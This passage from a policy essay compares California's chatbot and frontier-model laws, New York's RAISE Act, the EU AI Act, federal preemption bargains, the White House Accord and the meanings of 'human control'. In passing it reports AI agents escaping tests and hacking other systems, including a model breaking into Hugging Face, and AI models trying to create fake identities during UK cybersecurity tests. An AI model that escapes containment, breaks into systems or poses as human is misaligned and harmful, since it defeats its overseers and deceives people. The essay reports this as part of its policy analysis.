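| White House Accord | Frontier models | September 29, 2026 | Promises safety teams, auditors and board reviews | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 |
| Local votes on data centers | Present harms | November 3, 2026 | Restrict construction in various ways | Opponents of data centers won nearly all |

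The local votes on data centers count as a response to present harms because opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. CNBC counted 41 of these ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026).

### Lawmakers who backed both

The California Assembly passed SB 243 by a final vote of 59 to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Both chambers passed SB 53 in the same week. A bill needs votes from at least 41 of the 80 Assembly members and 21 of the 40 senators, so at least 20 Assembly members and 14 senators must have voted for both bills, even if everyone who did not support SB 243 voted for SB 53. The actual overlap was almost certainly much larger.

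Two US senators introduced bills of both kinds within a month. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing at which Adam Raine's father spoke, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI for federal testing, including for loss of control. In October they introduced another to keep AI companions away from minors.

Some campaigners have also moved between the two subjects. Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions.

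The laws of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Newsom signed California's new rules on chatbots and children two days after Coxon's resignation, when warnings of extinction were widely covered in the news. Lecher (2026) covered the signing in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The warnings evidently didn't stop Newsom from signing, but legislators had finished work on the bills before Coxon posted anything. The session that starts in 2027 will be the first in which such warnings could affect what California's legislators write.

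The ballot measures are a slightly better test, since people voted eight weeks after the warnings. Voters who had heard that AI might kill them still voted against data centers. But the data center question was already on the ballot, and voters did not have to choose between it and a rule on superintelligence.

### Strict bills failed on both sides

Governors in California and New York weakened or rejected the strictest bills of both kinds. If the two kinds of law were rivals, a strict law of one kind might instead have passed alongside a weak law of the other.

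When Newsom approved SB 243, he did not sign AB 1064, another chatbot bill. Child advocates thought AB 1064 protected children better, according to LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could rule out certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. SB 53 was a milder successor to the bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

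New York's RAISE Act was much weaker after Governor Hochul revised it. The legislature had passed it with mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, Hochul replaced the legislature's wording with text close to SB 53's. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but cut the maximum penalty to $3 million.

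Industry lobbying explains this pattern better than competition between the two frames does. TechNet, which lobbies for technology executives, opposed SB 243, arguing that it would stifle innovation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Common Sense Media also opposed it, but because of its "industry-friendly exemptions". Leading the Future, an AI industry campaign fund, ran attack ads against one of the RAISE Act's sponsors. Weak public demand is a less likely explanation, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that people in seven countries generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

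The two kinds of law may still have competed to some extent. Newsom may have felt able to sign only so many AI laws in one autumn, in which case signing SB 53 could be why he didn't sign AB 1064. Two states, both run by Democrats, are also a very small sample, and in California one man decided whether each bill became law. The two cases show that a legislature can pass both kinds of law in a year, but not what it would have passed if people had been discussing only one of the dangers.

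The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, regulates software for hiring and lending, and requires developers of the most powerful models to look for serious risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

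Europe also provides the best example of rules on present harms coming second. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on hiring, lending and other high-risk uses by up to 16 months, while the main duties for general-purpose models were already in force. A borrower turned down by a lender's software could fairly feel neglected, but the Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

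### Child safety as an exemption and as a price

Competition between the frames is easier to see in Washington, where the argument has been over whether to block state AI laws altogether.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter ban that exempted child safety laws, then abandoned it because the exemption seemed too weak. People who wanted to protect children therefore helped defeat a measure that could also have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, two bills on catastrophic AI risk which had not yet become law.

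President Trump tried again that December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety and data center infrastructure. The proposed exemptions did not include laws on frontier models, which address catastrophic risk. The order also created a team of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws, and it did not exempt child safety laws from those lawsuits.

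States mostly kept regulating AI. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described them as increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. PYMNTS' *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported that they were filling the gap left by Congress with protections for children and teenagers.

By then the White House was offering child safety as part of a bargain. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that it would accept three federal measures if Congress blocked state AI laws:

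- the Kids Online Safety Act;
- a law against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses;
- age checks online.

A legislator who cared mainly about teenagers might reasonably have taken that deal, which could have meant giving up SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is the closest example of the distraction hypothesis in the legislative record, but it reverses the usual complaint that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms, because legislators would have given up safeguards against a catastrophe to address a present harm.

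A House draft from the same month would have blocked state laws for three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would still override state laws, but would now also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The report appeared six days after Coxon's resignation. Senators rarely draft such a bill that quickly, so if either event influenced it, it was probably the summer's attack on Hugging Face rather than the resignation.

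Congress has accepted none of these bargains. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate. Two weeks later Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Congress as deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made the House's earlier proposals "obsolete". People who expect superintelligence soon cite the same rapid advances as a reason for governments to act immediately.

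The White House Accord took the place of a possible federal law. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to bring in outside evaluators and to have independent board members review the results. Trump, who still opposed legislation, called the promises "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce them.

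The companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and each company should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

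Some politicians wanted more, including Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime" in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). So far, the main alternative to a federal law on frontier models has been a voluntary promise about the same models, rather than a law on chatbots.

### What a chatbot law would do about a superintelligence

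Campaigners who fear superintelligence say that rules for chatbots leave it untouched. SB 243 is short enough to check this duty by duty.

SB 243 would not apply to a superintelligence while a California company used it only for its own research, even if the research led to an intelligence explosion inside the company. The law's text, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), places duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot available to the public and excludes any bot that a business uses only for its operations or for internal research.

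Now suppose that the company also offers the system to the public as a companion.

| Duty under SB 243 | Would it help to restrain a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Tell users it is not human if they could reasonably think it is | Slightly, by making it harder to pose as a person on the company's platform |
| Keep and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | Hardly, because it covers one kind of output |
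| Tell users known to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break | No |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual material for known minors | No |
| Report crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state every year | No |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | No |
| Pay damages to people injured by a violation, and obey court orders to comply | Slightly, by making the company more careful |

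The disclosure duty matters because an AI system could get money or help from people more easily by pretending to be human. During the UK's cybersecurity tests, AI models had already tried to create fake identities. But the duty binds the company, so a system that had escaped the company's control would not display the notice.

Under the reporting duty, the annual report "shall include only" the listed information about suicide, so a company that caught its chatbot manipulating users for some other purpose could not report it there. Regulators could learn a lot from regular reports on what a powerful system had done, and changing a few words of the law would give the state one reporting channel for both dangers.

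The right to sue is the most adaptable part of the law, even though it covers only violations of the law's own rules. An injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. People can also sue over AI that isn't a companion. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer-fraud law because its model broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors of unpredictable claims over its chatbots and acknowledged that AI's growing autonomy could increase the harm it does. Fear of such claims could make a company more careful, but only if smaller failures come before a fatal one.

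SB 243 doesn't require testing before release, protection against theft of the model or a reliable way to shut it down, and it doesn't limit the computing power used in training. Those measures would all bear more directly on a superintelligence. The law doesn't block them either, because its last section leaves every duty under other laws in place.

SB 53, in turn, would not count Adam Raine's death as a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A thousand similar deaths in separate homes would not count either, because they would not be a single incident. A government that passed only one of these laws would leave serious harms uncovered, whichever it chose.

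The two laws share a weakness, because each requires a plan for preventing harm and the plan may not work. After Newsom signed SB 243, Garcia said it had "ensured" that a chatbot could not talk to a child about suicide, but the law requires only a protocol for preventing such content. SB 53 requires a plan for preventing catastrophes, and the Accord requires a timetable for controls. Lawmakers regulate plans partly because nobody can yet guarantee what a language model will do. It is far easier for an inspector to check that a plan exists than to check whether it will work.

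Local votes on data centers may be the measures most likely to slow the building of more capable AI, though most of their supporters were thinking about their electricity bills. One town's refusal only moves the computers to another town or country, but refusals in many places could raise costs and cause delays. California also adopted new laws on data centers during Newsom's last year as governor, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026).

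### What "human control" means

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on this principle in 2027, as part of what he calls a Manchester Compact. China's account of the November talks between Presidents Trump and Xi similarly said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

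The phrase appeals to both sides of the dispute about AI risk, because those who fear superintelligence want people to be able to stop it, and those who fear dependence want people to go on making their own decisions. Both groups could sign the same declaration, as supporters of the Future of Life Institute's statement did in 2025.

They would be signing it for different reasons, because "human control" can mean at least four things:

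- **Control of the machine.** People can correct an AI system or switch it off.
- **Control of a decision.** A person approves a particular act, such as firing a weapon.
- **Control by the public.** Citizens, through their governments, decide what AI is for.
- **Control of one's own life.** A person's beliefs and choices remain their own.

When Adam Raine died, ChatGPT was under human control in the first sense, because OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn it at any time. His father described a loss of control in the fourth sense, and a treaty that guaranteed only the first would not have helped Adam.

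Burnham mostly uses the first sense. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the danger as AI that improves itself "without human direction". The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. Burnham also used the third sense when he said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The announcement does not address people coming to rely on AI too much.

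His reference to elected governments also shows how broad the phrase "human control" is. China's leaders could satisfy it by keeping AI firmly under the Communist Party, which few people in Britain would call control by the public. The wording may make an agreement possible because it doesn't specify which humans should be in charge.

The principle that humans must *always* retain control of AI commits governments to less than it seems to. Burnham's government rejected a ban on superintelligence in September and could adopt the principle two months later without contradicting itself. Nobody yet knows how to satisfy it for much stronger AI. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,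 calls for global action* (2026). Taken literally, the principle would forbid building any system without such proof, but Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and those will matter more than the principle's wording.

The most useful words in Burnham's proposal are "step in", because inspectors could test whether people can do so. They could order a company to shut down a model and check that the model stops. They could also have a hospital or a ministry work without its AI for a day, to see whether its staff could cope with a shutdown. Burnham's guardrails provide for something like the first test. If a standard also included the second, an agreement written with superintelligence in mind would cover dependence on AI too.
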